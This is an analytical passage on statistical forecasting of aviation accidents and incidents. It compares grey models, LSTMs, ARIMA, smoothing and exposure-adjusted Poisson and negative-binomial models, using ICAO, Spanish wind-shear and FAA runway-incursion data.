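Grey models come from a branch of systems theory that deals with partial information. GM(1,1) is a grey model with a first-order equation and one variable. It is appealing because it can run on as few as four or five values. *Modeling and evaluation of causal factors in emergency responses to fire accidents*, a paper on oil-storage fires, gives typical reasons for choosing it: accidents are highly random, the statistics are incomplete and the samples are small.

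The model fits an exponential curve to the running sum of the series. For the ICAO counts the steps are:

1. Add up the counts year by year, which gives 48, 96, 160, 226 and 321.
2. Average each neighbouring pair of sums, which gives 72, 128, 193 and 273.5.
3. Use least squares to fit the line count = b − a × averaged sum to the counts from 2021 to 2024. The result is a = −0.216 and b = 32.2.
4. Put a and b into the curve that this line implies for the running sum k years after 2020: (48 − b/a) × e^(−ak) + b/a, or about 197 × e^(0.216k) − 149.
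5. Subtract each year's sum from the next to get back to yearly counts.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual accidents | 48 | 64 | 66 | 95 | 85 |
| GM(1,1) | 48 | 59 | 73 | 91 | 113 (forecast) |

The average error on the four fitted years is 6%, but the forecast for 2025 is 33% too high. After the first year, a GM(1,1) curve can only grow or shrink by a constant percentage, here 24% a year. The curve therefore continues the growth of the pandemic recovery indefinitely and would forecast 333 accidents in 2030.

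The running sum makes the fit look better than it is. A sum of counts can never fall and is smoother than the counts, so an exponential curve will usually pass close to it. But the forecast depends on the differences between sums, which contain all the noise in the counts. If there had been 85 accidents in 2024 instead of 95, a change of about one standard deviation, the forecast for 2025 would have been 99 instead of 113. The same change moves the smoothing forecast by only 5.

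In the standard GM(1,1) model, the first count has no effect on the forecasts, because raising it shifts every running sum by the same amount and leaves the later differences unchanged. In the example, the first count could be 480 instead of 48 and the forecast would still be 113, so the model in effect fits two parameters to four numbers.

The methods give these forecasts for 2025:

| Method | Forecast | Error |
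|---|---|---|
| Average of 2020–2024 | 64 | 21 too low |
| Simple smoothing, α = 0.5 | 78 | 7 too low |
| Smoothing with a trend | 94 | 9 too high |
| Repeat the 2024 count | 95 | 10 too high |
| GM(1,1) | 113 | 28 too high |

One test year is not enough to rank the three methods in the middle of the table, since a count of 85 has a standard deviation of about 9. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the error in the grey forecast of 113, because a Poisson count with that mean would be 85 or lower less than 1% of the time.

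Grey-model studies often report only how well the model fits the data used to build it. *Exploration of the application of Grey-Markov models in the causality analysis* reports an average error of 8.3% for GM(1,1) on roundabout crashes from 2016 to 2021, the same six years used to fit the model. More elaborate versions, including one with a Markov-chain correction, had lower errors, but these were also measured on those six years. As the ICAO example shows, a model can fit this well and still forecast very poorly.

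Some variants keep the forecast from growing without limit. Li and Zhang (2022), in *Application of Combination Forecasting Model in Aircraft Failure Rate Forecasting*, use the grey Verhulst model, which replaces the exponential with an S-shaped curve that levels off. However, a few early counts rarely show where the curve will level off.

### Recurrent neural networks

A recurrent neural network reads a series one value at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. The most common type in this field is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It has a short-term memory h, which is also its output at each step, and a long-term memory c. When a new count x arrives, the network performs these calculations:

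| Part | Formula | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | F = σ(W₁·[h, x] + b₁) | sets how much of each old memory to keep |
| Input gate | I = σ(W₂·[h, x] + b₂) | sets how much new material to store |
| Candidate | G = tanh(W₃·[h, x] + b₃) | proposes the new material |
| Long-term memory | new c = F × c + I × G | combines old and new |
| Output gate | O = σ(W₄·[h, x] + b₄) | sets how much of the memory to use now |
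| Short-term memory | new h = O × tanh(new c) | feeds the forecast and the next step |

The function σ gives values between 0 and 1, so a gate can discard information, keep it or keep part of it. Tanh gives values between −1 and 1. A final layer turns h into a forecast. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights W and constants b to reduce the errors on past data.

An LSTM can model non-linear patterns that ARIMA cannot, but it needs far more data. Even a small one with 10 memory cells and one input has 480 weights and constants before the final layer, while a century of yearly totals provides only 100 data points. The network can therefore memorise the training data, including its random scatter, unless the analyst constrains it.

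Researchers have responded by using monthly data and adding other inputs. In *Research on Aviation Safety Prediction Based on Variable Selection and LSTM* (2022), Zeng, Guo and colleagues compiled 138 monthly values from reports to NASA's reporting system and forecast the monthly number of minor accidents in 2020. Their network uses possible causes of accidents, chosen by a statistical procedure, as well as past totals.

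Recent designs are more elaborate. *Research on small-sample aviation accidents prediction* (2026) applies a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the input data both forwards and backwards. The backward pass causes no leakage as long as the data end before the forecast date. The model also uses coordinate attention, a technique from image recognition that gives some input positions more weight than others. *VMD-BiGRU-ATT architecture for aviation failure events prediction* (2026) first splits the series into components, then applies attention and a bidirectional gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is similar to an LSTM but has fewer gates.

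Each part added to a model can capture more structure, but it also adds settings to estimate or choose, which is a particular problem with small samples. Such models should be judged by whether they beat exponential smoothing on later data not used to build them.

Complex causes do not guarantee a predictable pattern in accident totals. When many flights each carry a small independent risk, the total behaves much like a Poisson count, however complex the causes of each accident. The usual argument for non-linear models is nevertheless that accidents have complex causes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear Time Series Analysis and Prediction of General Aviation Accidents*, argue that linear models cannot explain the interactions behind general aviation accidents, and use chaos theory instead.

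### Li's forecasts of world accidents to 2025

*Analysis and Forecast of Global Civil Aviation Accidents for the Period 1942-2016* (Li, 2019) applied ARIMA to 75 years of world civil aviation accidents and casualties, one of the longest series in the field. Li considered this the first time-series research on aviation accidents, although the 2013 ARIMA paper came earlier.

Li first tested for trends with the Mann-Kendall test, which checks how often later values exceed earlier ones, and also tested for sudden changes. Casualties rose to a peak of 2,373 in 1972 and then declined. Accidents fell significantly in every phase of flight except landing. The en-route and approach phases had the most accidents. The tests showed no sudden change in total accidents but showed one in total casualties in 2013. Li then used an ARIMA(1,0,1) model to forecast accidents and casualties up to 2025.

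The zero in ARIMA(1,0,1) means no differencing. The model therefore treats the series as fluctuating around a fixed mean μ, and its forecasts move back towards that mean:

forecast h years ahead = μ + φ^(h−1) × (forecast for next year − μ).

If φ were 0.8, the forecast for 2025 would have closed about 83% of the gap between the 2017 forecast and the mean. Assuming a return to the mean is questionable for a series with a lasting decline. The average for 1942 to 2016 includes the deadly 1970s, so a model of this kind tends to raise its casualty forecasts towards an outdated level. This effect is weak only if φ is close to 1.

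The Aviation Safety Network's yearly figures give an idea of how difficult such forecasts were. They cover fatal accidents to airliners, roughly aircraft that can carry 14 or more passengers. The figures for the first two years in the table come from International Airport Review, those for 2018 from African Aerospace's *Aviation Safety Network reports increase in fatal air accidents*, and those for 2019 from Creedy (2020), *2019 still one of aviation's safest years despite 737 MAX*. The figures for the last two years come from the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), and their death counts exclude people on the ground.

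| Year | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 16 | 303 |
| 2017 | 10 | 44 |
| 2018 | 15 | 556 |
| 2019 | 20 | 283 |
| 2024 | 15 | 268 |
| 2025 | 12 | 420 |

Using the 2016 figures as the forecast for each of the five later years in the table would have been off by an average of 3.2 accidents and 137 deaths a year. Even using the average of those five years, had it been known in advance, would have helped little, with average misses of 2.7 accidents and 139 deaths. To justify the extra work, an ARIMA model would have to beat the forecast based on 2016, using the same definition of an accident.

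The accident counts vary about as much as expected from a Poisson distribution with a constant mean. Deaths vary far more because they also depend on how many people were on board the few aircraft that crashed. In ICAO's figures for 2025, one accident accounted for 260 of the 387 deaths. The order of past totals contains almost no information about whether the next crash will involve a nearly empty cargo aircraft or a full airliner, so none of these methods can produce a point forecast of yearly deaths that has much value.

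### Mackarov's comparison of methods

Mackarov (2024), in *Time Series Analysis*, asked whether newer methods beat ARIMA on crash counts. Mackarov grouped a table of crashes from 1908 to 2009 into periods of 6, 10 and 12 months. The test data were the last 20% of the 6- and 10-month series and the last 10% of the 12-month series, or roughly 40, 24 and 10 values.

The original series was not stationary. The Dickey-Fuller test gave a p-value of 0.38, too high to rule out a drifting level, and differencing brought the p-value close to zero. ARIMA did best on the 10- and 12-month series, where it picked up a sharp fall in crashes during the test period. For these series, Mackarov chose the orders by hand from the autocorrelation plots. The orders an automatic search rated best gave worse forecasts. On the 6-month series, ARIMA predicted only the average of the test data.

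Among the networks, GRUs smoothed the data too much, while ordinary and bidirectional LSTMs followed the trend and got the average level right. Mackarov judged this "not very much of progress, in comparison with ARIMA". Two kernel methods, kernel ridge regression and support vector regression, gave the best results. They fit a curve by doing linear regression in a space with many more dimensions. After an arcsine transformation of the counts, they reproduced the sharp peaks and troughs of the test data with a slight lag.

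The lag weakens the case for the kernel methods. Suppose that the counts alternate between 10 and 20. A forecaster who always repeats the last count draws the same zigzag one step late and is wrong by 10 every time. A forecast can therefore look accurate on a graph and have no skill. Mackarov notes that even a small lag greatly increases the average percentage error, and suggests averaging that error over groups of periods. But for a regulator planning for next year, a forecast that shows a peak a year late has missed it. The study doesn't compare the kernel methods with a forecast that repeats the last count, which would have shown whether they have any skill.

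The methods may also have been given different information. ARIMA forecasts typically settle at the average when they extend many periods ahead, whereas a forecast that follows each peak one step late typically comes from a model that receives each actual count before predicting the next. If so, the comparison was partly between forecasting many years ahead and forecasting one period ahead.

Mackarov also tried several kinds of network and 15 activation functions, chose the arcsine transformation because the series resembled a sine wave, and presented the best results. If the test data influenced these choices, the reported forecasts benefited from leakage. The evidence suggests only that, on this one series, recurrent networks had little or no clear advantage over ARIMA. The apparent advantage of the kernel methods has yet to be tested against the simplest baseline.

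### Where extrapolation fails

The shortage of data affects every method here, including those with few parameters. In an autoregressive model with a true φ of 0.5, 27 yearly counts give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.17. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so a forecaster can hardly tell a shock that disappears within a year or two from one that lasts most of a decade. Switching to monthly totals adds data points, but they cover the same accidents and each count is noisier.

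Standard ARIMA software also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution with a constant spread. This is reasonable for large counts but not for small ones, because counts are whole numbers and cannot be negative. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports intervals of about ±1.7 incidents that extended below zero, and calls this "a modeling artifact for count data". Assuming a constant spread is a problem even when the intervals stay positive. If a country's average falls from 40 accidents a year to 10, the Poisson standard deviation falls from 6.3 to 3.2. A model that estimates one spread from the whole history will then give intervals that are too wide for the present.

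The lack of a traffic term is more serious, because traffic and the risk per flight can move in opposite directions. According to IATA, the fatal accident rate fell by nearly 40%, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. When traffic grows, the total number of fatal accidents falls by less than the rate does. Extrapolating the total works only while traffic and risk both follow their earlier trends.

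AirlineGeeks' figures show accidents falling from 114 in 2019 to 48 in 2020, as airlines grounded much of their fleets. Exponential smoothing with α = 0.5 and a starting level of 114 would have forecast 114 accidents for 2020 and 81 for 2021, against 48 in both years. It would not have caught up until 2022, when it would have forecast 64.5 against a count of 64. The plain ARIMA model in the Chinese study of incidents also had its largest error in 2020. Versions that included flight hours mostly fitted better, although the study tested them on the same years it had used to build them.

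After such a break, a forecaster has no good option using the series alone. Keeping the old data ties the forecast to conditions that no longer hold, while dropping them leaves only a few counts. Fitting a trend to the recovery produces forecasts like the 113 accidents from GM(1,1).

### Why simple extrapolation is still hard to beat

In ordinary years these weaknesses often add little error. For a country that averages 10 accidents a year at constant risk, chance alone sets a minimum RMSE of 3.16 accidents, and smoothing with α = 0.2 gives 3.33. Any other method could therefore reduce the error by at most about 5%, which is too little to detect in a test over a few years. Smoothing has one parameter, runs in a spreadsheet and needs no forecast of anything else, whereas a model that uses traffic needs an estimate of next year's traffic.

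Comparisons in other fields support the simple methods for short horizons. Talamanova and Pllana (2022), in *Data-driven Real-time Short-term Prediction of Air Quality*, found that exponential smoothing did better than ARIMA and an LSTM when they considered accuracy and computing time together. *Data-driven jet fuel demand forecasting* (2025), a study of Copenhagen Airport, found that models without outside variables were more accurate when the data on those variables were poor. With good data, outside variables could help, but in one case study they lowered an LSTM's errors by only about 5%. Neither air quality nor fuel demand behaves like a rare count, so these results are only indirect evidence about accidents.

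More elaborate methods can improve more on smoothing when counts are large. At 10 events a month, chance scatter is 32% of the mean, enough to hide a 20% seasonal swing for years. The scatter falls to about 3% at 1,000 events a month, and the same swing is obvious within a year or two. Seasonal ARIMA models and LSTMs are therefore more likely to help with monthly incident reports, which can number in the thousands, than with accidents.

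## Count models that adjust for traffic

Count models with an exposure term separate traffic from the risk per flight, which extrapolation of totals does not. They estimate the number of occurrences per flight from past data and multiply it by the traffic expected in the next period. Most use the Poisson distribution or the wider negative binomial distribution, so they assign a probability to every possible count and zero probability to negative counts.

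### The Poisson-gamma model

Let x be the number of occurrences in a period with n operations (take-offs and landings), and let λ be the rate per operation. The model assumes that x has a Poisson distribution with mean λn. Since nobody knows λ exactly, the forecaster describes it with a probability distribution too, usually a gamma distribution. Its density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−pλ),

with mean a/p and variance a/p². The gamma distribution is convenient because of how it combines with the Poisson. The probability of x occurrences, as a function of λ, is proportional to λ^x e^(−nλ). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which gives

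λ^(a+x−1) e^(−(p+n)λ).

The updated distribution is also a gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and p + n in place of p, so an update takes only two additions. The prior works like an earlier record of a occurrences in p operations, and each new period adds x occurrences and n operations to that record. The updated rate, (a + x)/(p + n), lies between the prior rate a/p and the observed rate x/n. It moves closer to the observed rate as traffic accumulates.

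To forecast a new period with n operations, the forecaster averages the Poisson distribution over all the rates that the gamma distribution allows. The result is a negative binomial distribution:

P(x) = [Γ(a+x) ÷ (x! Γ(a))] × [p/(p+n)]^a × [n/(p+n)]^x,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. If m = na/p is the mean, then

variance = m + m²/a.

The first term is the Poisson variance. The second comes from uncertainty about the rate, and it shrinks as the record grows. Suppose an airport had 2 occurrences in its last 100,000 operations and expects another 100,000. With a negligible prior, the forecast has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2 + 4/2 = 4, twice the Poisson variance. If the same rate came from 200 occurrences in 10 million operations, the variance would be 2.02. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure*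 (2026), which applies this kind of model to airline demand, lists as an advantage that the forecast widens automatically when data are sparse, so no ad hoc safety factor is needed.

The prior matters most when no occurrences have been recorded. An airport with none in 100,000 operations has an observed rate of zero, which would imply that an occurrence is impossible if used as a forecast. Adding a prior equivalent to one occurrence in 100,000 operations raises the estimate to one in 200,000.

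### A constant rate and Spanish wind shear

Flores and colleagues start from this model for each of their 86 Spanish occurrence types. Their main example is wind shear, a change in wind speed or direction over a short distance, which is most dangerous to slow aircraft near the ground. Spain recorded 127 wind-shear occurrences in 2010, 97 in 2011 and 187 in 2012. That makes 411 in 6.185 million operations. There were 1.791 million operations in 2013, so with a negligible prior the forecast for that year is

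mean = 411 ÷ 6.185 million × 1.791 million = 119

variance = 119 + 119²/411 = 153, so the standard deviation is about 12.

Spain recorded 275, more than 12 standard deviations above the forecast. The problem persists when the calculation is repeated for later years. The forecast in the last column uses only the previous year's rate, and both forecasts use each year's actual traffic.

| Year | Operations (millions) | Recorded | Constant-rate forecast (standard deviation) | Forecast from last year's rate |
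|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.791 | 275 | 119 (12) | 174 |
| 2014 | 1.833 | 409 | 158 (14) | 281 |
| 2015 | 1.903 | 410 | 212 (16) | 425 |
| 2016 | 2.045 | 489 | 263 (18) | 441 |
| 2017 | 2.174 | 523 | 315 (19) | 520 |
| 2018 | 2.300 | 528 | 363 (20) | 553 |

The constant-rate forecast misses by an average of 201 occurrences, while the forecast based on last year's rate misses by 53. The rapid rise in the rate ended after 2014, but the constant-rate forecast was still 165 too low in 2018 because it gives a flight in 2010 the same weight as one in 2017. The second variance term in its intervals accounts for uncertainty about a constant rate but not for changes in the rate, so the intervals narrowed relative to the forecast even though the forecast remained wrong.

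Adjusting for traffic helped little here either. Between 2012 and 2013, operations fell by 7% while wind-shear occurrences rose by 47%. Almost all the rise was in less serious events. The three most serious of the five severity classes together had one to six occurrences a year throughout, with no upward trend, so more complete reporting of minor events could explain much of the increase.

### Letting the rate change

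To allow for trends and seasons, Flores and colleagues replace the fixed rate with one that moves from month to month:

log λ = level + seasonal effect + random error

level = previous level + previous growth + random change

growth = previous growth + random change.

Modelling the logarithm of the rate keeps the rate positive. Because the growth rate can change over time, the forecast can level off after a rise ends, unlike a forecast from the grey model GM(1,1). The seasonal part has 11 free values because the 12 monthly effects must add up to zero. In the 2010 wind-shear data, the rate in February, the highest month, was about seven times the rate in September, the lowest, but a single year with 127 occurrences gives only a rough seasonal pattern.

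These additions rule out the simple update, so the forecasts rely on a simulation method called a particle filter. A program generates many possible combinations of level, growth and season, and weights each by how probable it makes the latest count. It then projects the weighted combinations one month ahead and averages the Poisson distributions they imply to produce the forecast.

The 86 occurrence types needed these extensions to very different degrees:

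| Pattern in the rate | Number of types |
|---|---|
| None (constant rate) | 25 |
| Trend only | 44 |
| Trend and season | 12 |
| Season only | 1 |
| Season and traffic stress | 3 |
| Traffic stress only | 1 |

The model needed a trend for 56 types, a seasonal effect for 16 and a stress effect for 4. The constant-rate model was adequate for fewer than a third of the types. The true share may be even lower, since a changing rate is hard to detect in a type with few occurrences.

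**Traffic stress** means that the rate rises with traffic. The model sets λ = an + b plus a random error, so the expected count is an² + bn. If b were zero, 10% more traffic would bring 21% more occurrences. The example is warnings from the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which alerts pilots to nearby aircraft. Flores and colleagues suggest that heavy traffic puts pressure on pilots and controllers. The number of possible pairs of aircraft might also contribute, because it grows roughly with the square of the traffic.

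The stress term reduced the MSE for TCAS warnings from 45.67 to 36.57 and Theil's U from 0.82 to 0.77, and it improved interval coverage. The reported MAE and MAPE imply roughly 24 warnings a month, so chance alone would produce an MSE of about 24. On that estimate, the stress term removed around two-fifths of the error that a better model could avoid.

Grouping airports lets rates differ between places with different conditions. For wind shear, a cluster analysis separated 10 airports in temperate coastal areas from the rest. Each group has its own level, growth and seasonal pattern, but both use the same prior. The national forecast is the sum of the two groups' forecasts. The 86 types counted above do not include group effects.

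**Uncertain traffic** matters for forecasts a year or more ahead. The model then gives traffic its own level and trend, draws possible traffic figures from the resulting distribution, and uses each draw in the Poisson forecast. How much this widens the intervals depends on the size of the count. If the traffic forecast has a standard deviation of 5% and the expected count is m,

variance ≈ m + (0.05m)².

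The standard deviation rises only from 3.16 to 3.20 for 10 expected accidents, but from 32 to 59 for 1,000 expected incidents. Uncertainty about traffic therefore hardly affects a forecast of rare accidents in normal times, but it can be the main source of uncertainty in a forecast of common incidents.

The framework can also link two types of occurrence, so that the rate of one depends on the rate of the other. In a test, this lowered the MSE from 245.25 to 159.54, but the data for the second type were simulated with the link built in. The result shows that the algorithm can use such a link when there is one, but not how often real occurrence types are linked.

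The model's last component divides each forecast total among the five severity classes in proportion to their counts. Each class's count is the number of recorded occurrences plus a small hypothetical number set by experts. For wind shear, the counts from the most to the least serious class are 2, 4, 26, 2,881 and 150, which add up to 3,063. The model forecast 35.38 occurrences for January 2019 and assigned 2,881/3,063 of them, or about 33, to the fourth class.

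This step assumes that each class's share of occurrences stays constant, but the shares changed in the wind-shear data. The three most serious classes made up 2.4% of occurrences in 2010–2012 and 0.4% in 2016–2018. The pooled shares would predict 5.5 occurrences in those classes out of the 528 in 2018, but Spain recorded 2. With fixed shares, the forecast of serious events rises when minor reports increase. The estimate for the accident class is even less certain because half of its count of 2 comes from the experts' prior. The study also outlines a correction for under-reporting of the less serious classes.

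### How the wind-shear forecasts scored

The full wind-shear model combines trend, season and airport groups. Flores and colleagues compared its one-month-ahead forecasts with those of five other models. Four were GLARMA and INGARCH models, each tried with a Poisson and a negative binomial distribution. GLARMA adapts ARIMA's autoregressive and moving-average terms to counts. In INGARCH, the expected count depends on earlier counts and earlier expected counts. The fifth was an ordinary dynamic linear model, which lets levels and trends change but treats counts as normally distributed.

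| Model | MSE | MAE | MAPE | Theil's U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full wind-shear model | 296.74 | 11.96 | 53% | 0.91 |
| Poisson GLARMA | 350.33 | 13.35 | 63% | 0.94 |
| Dynamic linear model | 379.70 | 14.53 | 80% | 1.03 |
| Negative binomial GLARMA | 392.35 | 14.03 | 65% | 0.99 |
| Poisson INGARCH | 425.51 | 14.81 | 61% | 1.03 |
| Negative binomial INGARCH | 471.22 | 15.37 | 59% | 1.09 |

The full model is best on all four scores, but the ranking of the other five models depends on the score. Negative binomial INGARCH has the best MAPE of the five but the worst MSE. Both INGARCH models beat both GLARMA models on MAPE but do worse on MSE, probably because the monthly counts grew over time. An error of 10 is about 125% of a typical month in 2011 but 23% of one in 2018, so the early, low-count months dominate MAPE, while the later months have more influence on MSE.

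The full model's intervals also did well. Their coverage was close to the stated levels, with slight under-coverage between 50% and 95%, and compared favourably with that of the rival models. This coverage required wide intervals. The forecast for January 2019 had a mean of 35.38 and a standard deviation of 26.55, whereas a Poisson distribution with the same mean has a standard deviation of 5.9, so nearly all of the uncertainty was about the rate.

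Spain recorded an average of 28 wind-shear occurrences a month from 2010 to 2018, so a forecaster who knew the true rate for every month would still have an MSE of about 28. The best model's MSE is more than ten times that, and better information about weather or reporting practice could in principle reduce it a great deal. Forecasts of rare accident totals have less room to improve because chance sets a tight limit on their accuracy.

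The size of the model's advantage over the other methods is less certain than the table suggests. A U of 0.91 means an RMSE only 9% lower than that of a forecast that repeats last month's count, and the comparison doesn't include exponential smoothing or any other simple seasonal method. The study describes its point forecasts as significantly better but reports no significance test.

The study also seems to have tested the models on different months. If U compares each model's error with that of a baseline that repeats the last count, dividing the model's MSE by U² gives the baseline's MSE, which should be the same for all models tested on the same months. It is about 358 for the full model and the dynamic linear model but about 400 for the other four. Unless the study used another version of U, the GLARMA and INGARCH models were tested on months that were harder to forecast. U adjusts for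 this. The full model's RMSE is about 3% lower than Poisson GLARMA's when compared using U, and 8% lower when compared using the raw MSEs.

Some of the model's settings also came from the data it then forecast. Flores and colleagues estimated the variances of the random changes from the observations by maximum likelihood. They took the starting level, growth and seasonal effects from the 12 months of 2010, which the model also forecast. They identified the trend, season and airport groups from the data for 2010 to 2018. The starting values probably didn't distort the forecasts much, since the study found that setting them to zero had little effect beyond the first observations.

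The variances matter more, because they determine how quickly the forecasts react to new counts, much as α does in exponential smoothing. A forecaster in 2012 could not have used the steep rise of the next two years to estimate them. The competing models may have had the same advantage, but the paper does not explain how it fitted them or whether they used the traffic figures. The study made only one forecast beyond its data, for 2019, and had no counts to test it against. The reported scores are therefore an optimistic guide to performance in later years.

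### Negative-binomial regression

The Poisson-gamma model has one unknown rate for all periods. Negative-binomial regression instead allows every observation to depart from its expected value by its own random factor. *Bayesian Node Edge Modeling of Road Crashes in Central Bogotá* (2026) gives the standard derivation. The count has a Poisson distribution with mean μg, where μ is the expected count and g is a gamma-distributed factor with mean 1 and variance 1/φ. Averaging over g gives a negative binomial distribution with

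variance = μ + μ²/φ.

The formula has the same form as the one for the Poisson-gamma forecast, but φ does not grow as data accumulate. Here φ describes real variation between years or places that the model's variables do not explain. A small φ means strong overdispersion, and the model approaches the Poisson as φ becomes very large.

The expected count comes from a regression equation:

log μ = log(traffic) + constant + effects of other variables.

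The traffic term, called an offset, has a coefficient of 1, so doubling the traffic doubles the expected count. The other effects multiply the accident rate.

Kolomiiets (2026), in *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements*, uses this model to compare 565 US airports with control towers. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway or in the protected zone around it. The data come from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and contain 27,079 incursions in 919.7 million operations during fiscal years 2008 to 2024, or 29.4 per million. The model has an effect for each airport and each year, and adjusts for hub size and for the shares of general aviation and local flying, which is mostly training. Kolomiiets runs the platform that supplied the incursion file, but has released the data and code, and the inputs can be traced to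 public FAA files.

Each observation is one airport in one year. The mean count is 2.83 and the variance is 24.34, so the dispersion index is 8.61, compared with 1 for a Poisson distribution. The index alone is weak evidence against the Poisson model, since counts from busy and quiet airports would differ widely even if every airport had the same rate and only Poisson scatter. The estimate of φ, 2.99, is more informative because it describes the scatter left after the adjustments. For an airport with an expected count of 3 incursions, the variance is about 6, twice the Poisson value. For an expected count of 30, the standard deviation is about 18, compared with 5.5 under the Poisson model.

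The negative binomial model also did better than the Poisson model in leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each observation with a model fitted to all the others. Its total logarithmic score was better by about 1,510, with a standard error of 251, which means it gave the observed counts about 17% more probability on average. Adding a component for extra zeros brought no improvement, even though 41% of the observations were zero. The negative binomial model still underestimates the extremes. The highest count for any airport in one year was 171, while the highest count in data simulated from the model averaged 90.

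When Kolomiiets let the data determine the coefficient on log(traffic), it was between 0.68 and 0.83, depending on hub size, so incursions increased less than proportionally with traffic. At 0.68, an airport with twice the traffic of another would be expected to have only 60% more incursions. Rates per million operations therefore make busy airports look safer than similar quiet ones. This is the opposite of the stress effect in Spanish TCAS warnings, but the two results are compatible because the Spanish model follows one country over time, while the incursion model mostly compares different airports. Forecasters should be careful about using a coefficient estimated across airports to predict how traffic growth will affect incursions at a single airport.

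### Shrinkage and uncertain rankings

A small airport can have a very high or very low observed rate by luck. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling its estimate towards the average for similar airports. If similar airports would expect μ incursions and this one recorded y, the gamma update described above gives

estimate = wμ + (1 − w)y, where w = φ/(φ + μ).

Suppose φ is 2. An airport that recorded 6 incursions where 2 were expected has w = 0.5 and an estimate of 4. An airport that recorded 600 where 200 were expected has w = 0.01 and an estimate of 596. Both recorded three times the expected number, but only the second has enough data for its estimate to stay close to the recorded count.

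This method is called empirical Bayes because the prior comes from data. According to *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021), British researchers introduced it to road safety in 1981 and Ezra Hauer later refined it. The same source notes that analysts normally use each site's count twice, once to estimate μ and again as y, which is a theoretical flaw. The flaw matters less with 565 airports than it would with ten, because each airport has little influence on μ.

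Shrinkage can greatly improve accuracy. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (1975), Efron and Morris applied it to three problems, including the prediction of baseball averages. In each, shrinkage had less than half the mean squared error of the unadjusted averages.

Shrinkage had a smaller effect for runway incursions, because 17 years of data give an average of 48 incursions per airport. The variation between airports, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. Shrinkage would matter far more with a single year of data, which averages fewer than 3 incursions per airport. The empirical Bayes rates ranked the airports in almost the same order as the full model, with a rank correlation of 0.999. The full model's main benefit is that it shows how uncertain each rank is.

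Kolomiiets measured that uncertainty by drawing thousands of sets of plausible rates from the fitted model and ranking the airports in each set. The middle 90% of an airport's ranks spanned a median of 134 places, nearly a quarter of the list. Ranks were much more certain for airports with the highest rates. Joplin, Missouri, with 79 incursions in about 390,000 operations, had an interval from 562nd to 565th, where 565th is the highest rate. There were 199 airports with at least a 90% probability of a rate above the national median, and 209 with at most a 10% probability. The other 157 could not be placed clearly above or below the median.

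The definition of exposure affected the list of 199 airports more than the statistical details did. Leaving local flights out of the traffic count moved 66 airports onto or off the list, while doubling or halving the scale of the prior for differences between airports moved at most two.

### The FAA's threshold and regression to the mean

The FAA uses a simpler rule to find places that need new taxiway layouts, signs or lighting. Its *Airports Runway Incursion Mitigation (RIM) Program* lists locations that had three or more incursions in a calendar year or averaged at least one a year over ten years. The rule does not account for traffic or chance.

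Kolomiiets compared this list with the model's results. Of the 77 airports with a listed location, 59 (77%) were among the 199 that probably had rates above the median, compared with the 35% expected if the listed airports were a random selection. However, 19 of the 77 had rank intervals that included the median, so their overall rates could easily be ordinary. The other 140 of the 199 airports had no listed location, so Kolomiiets concludes that the count rule misses more airports than it finds.

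That conclusion is too strong, because the list contains only locations where the problem is unresolved. *Runway Incursion Mitigation Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Summary Report* (Healey, Debban and colleagues, 2026) also names the locations that the program has already treated. Eight of the top 15 airports in Kolomiiets's ranking have no listed location, but four of those eight (Crystal, Idaho Falls, Quad Cities and Addison) had treated locations, which the count rule had found earlier.

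The two methods also have different purposes. The FAA looks for individual dangerous junctions between taxiways and runways, which can exist at an airport with an ordinary overall rate. Its staff also review the locations that meet the threshold. In the 2025 update, 17 locations met it and the FAA added 11.

Selecting places by their recent counts also makes it harder for the FAA to assess the results. Healey and colleagues report that the average at 98 treated locations fell by 77%, from 0.83 incursions a year before the work to 0.19 afterwards. They describe no correction for regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high count to be followed by a more ordinary one. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) explains that road sites chosen for their high accident counts would probably improve even without treatment, so a simple before-and-after comparison is likely to overstate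 the benefit.

For example, one of the FAA's locations, at Cleveland Hopkins airport, had five incursions in 2008 and none in the next 11 years. The airport finished rebuilding it in November 2020, and there have been none since. Another location, at Manchester-Boston airport, had ten incursions in 2008 but none from 2012 until the work ended in 2022. Counting the old incursions as the "before" figure attributes to the work a fall that happened years earlier.

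Shrinkage provides a better baseline. Suppose similar locations average 1.5 incursions in ten years, one location had 5, and φ is 2. The estimate for that location is 3.0, so its count would be expected to fall from 5 to 3 even without treatment, and only a drop below 3 would be evidence that the treatment helped.

Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain every improvement. A location at Crystal Airport in Minneapolis had seven incursions in the five years to 2020, when its taxiways were rebuilt, and none in the following four. At a steady 1.4 a year, the probability of four years without an incursion would be about 0.4%. But with 98 locations to choose from, one such case is not proof. The FAA would need to apply the correction to all of them to find out how much of the 77% is due to the work.

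### From past rates to a forecast

Kolomiiets estimates past rates and does not forecast. The study leaves out the 1,477 incursions recorded in fiscal year 2025 because the traffic file had only projected operations for that year. Its cross-validation uses data from later years to predict each observation, so it does not test forecasting either. The Spanish model does forecast the next month, although some of its settings came from later data.

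Even a well-estimated past rate can be a poor guide to the next year. The national incursion rate rose from 18.8 per million in 2008 to 47.5 in 2017 and was 28.6 in 2024, and changes in recording contributed to these swings. The model gives each year a separate random effect, with a standard deviation of 0.27 on the log scale. Using 2024's traffic, it would forecast about 1,700 incursions for 2025, with a 90% interval from roughly 1,100 to 2,600. The recorded count of 1,477 is well inside that interval, but the interval is too wide to be much help in planning.

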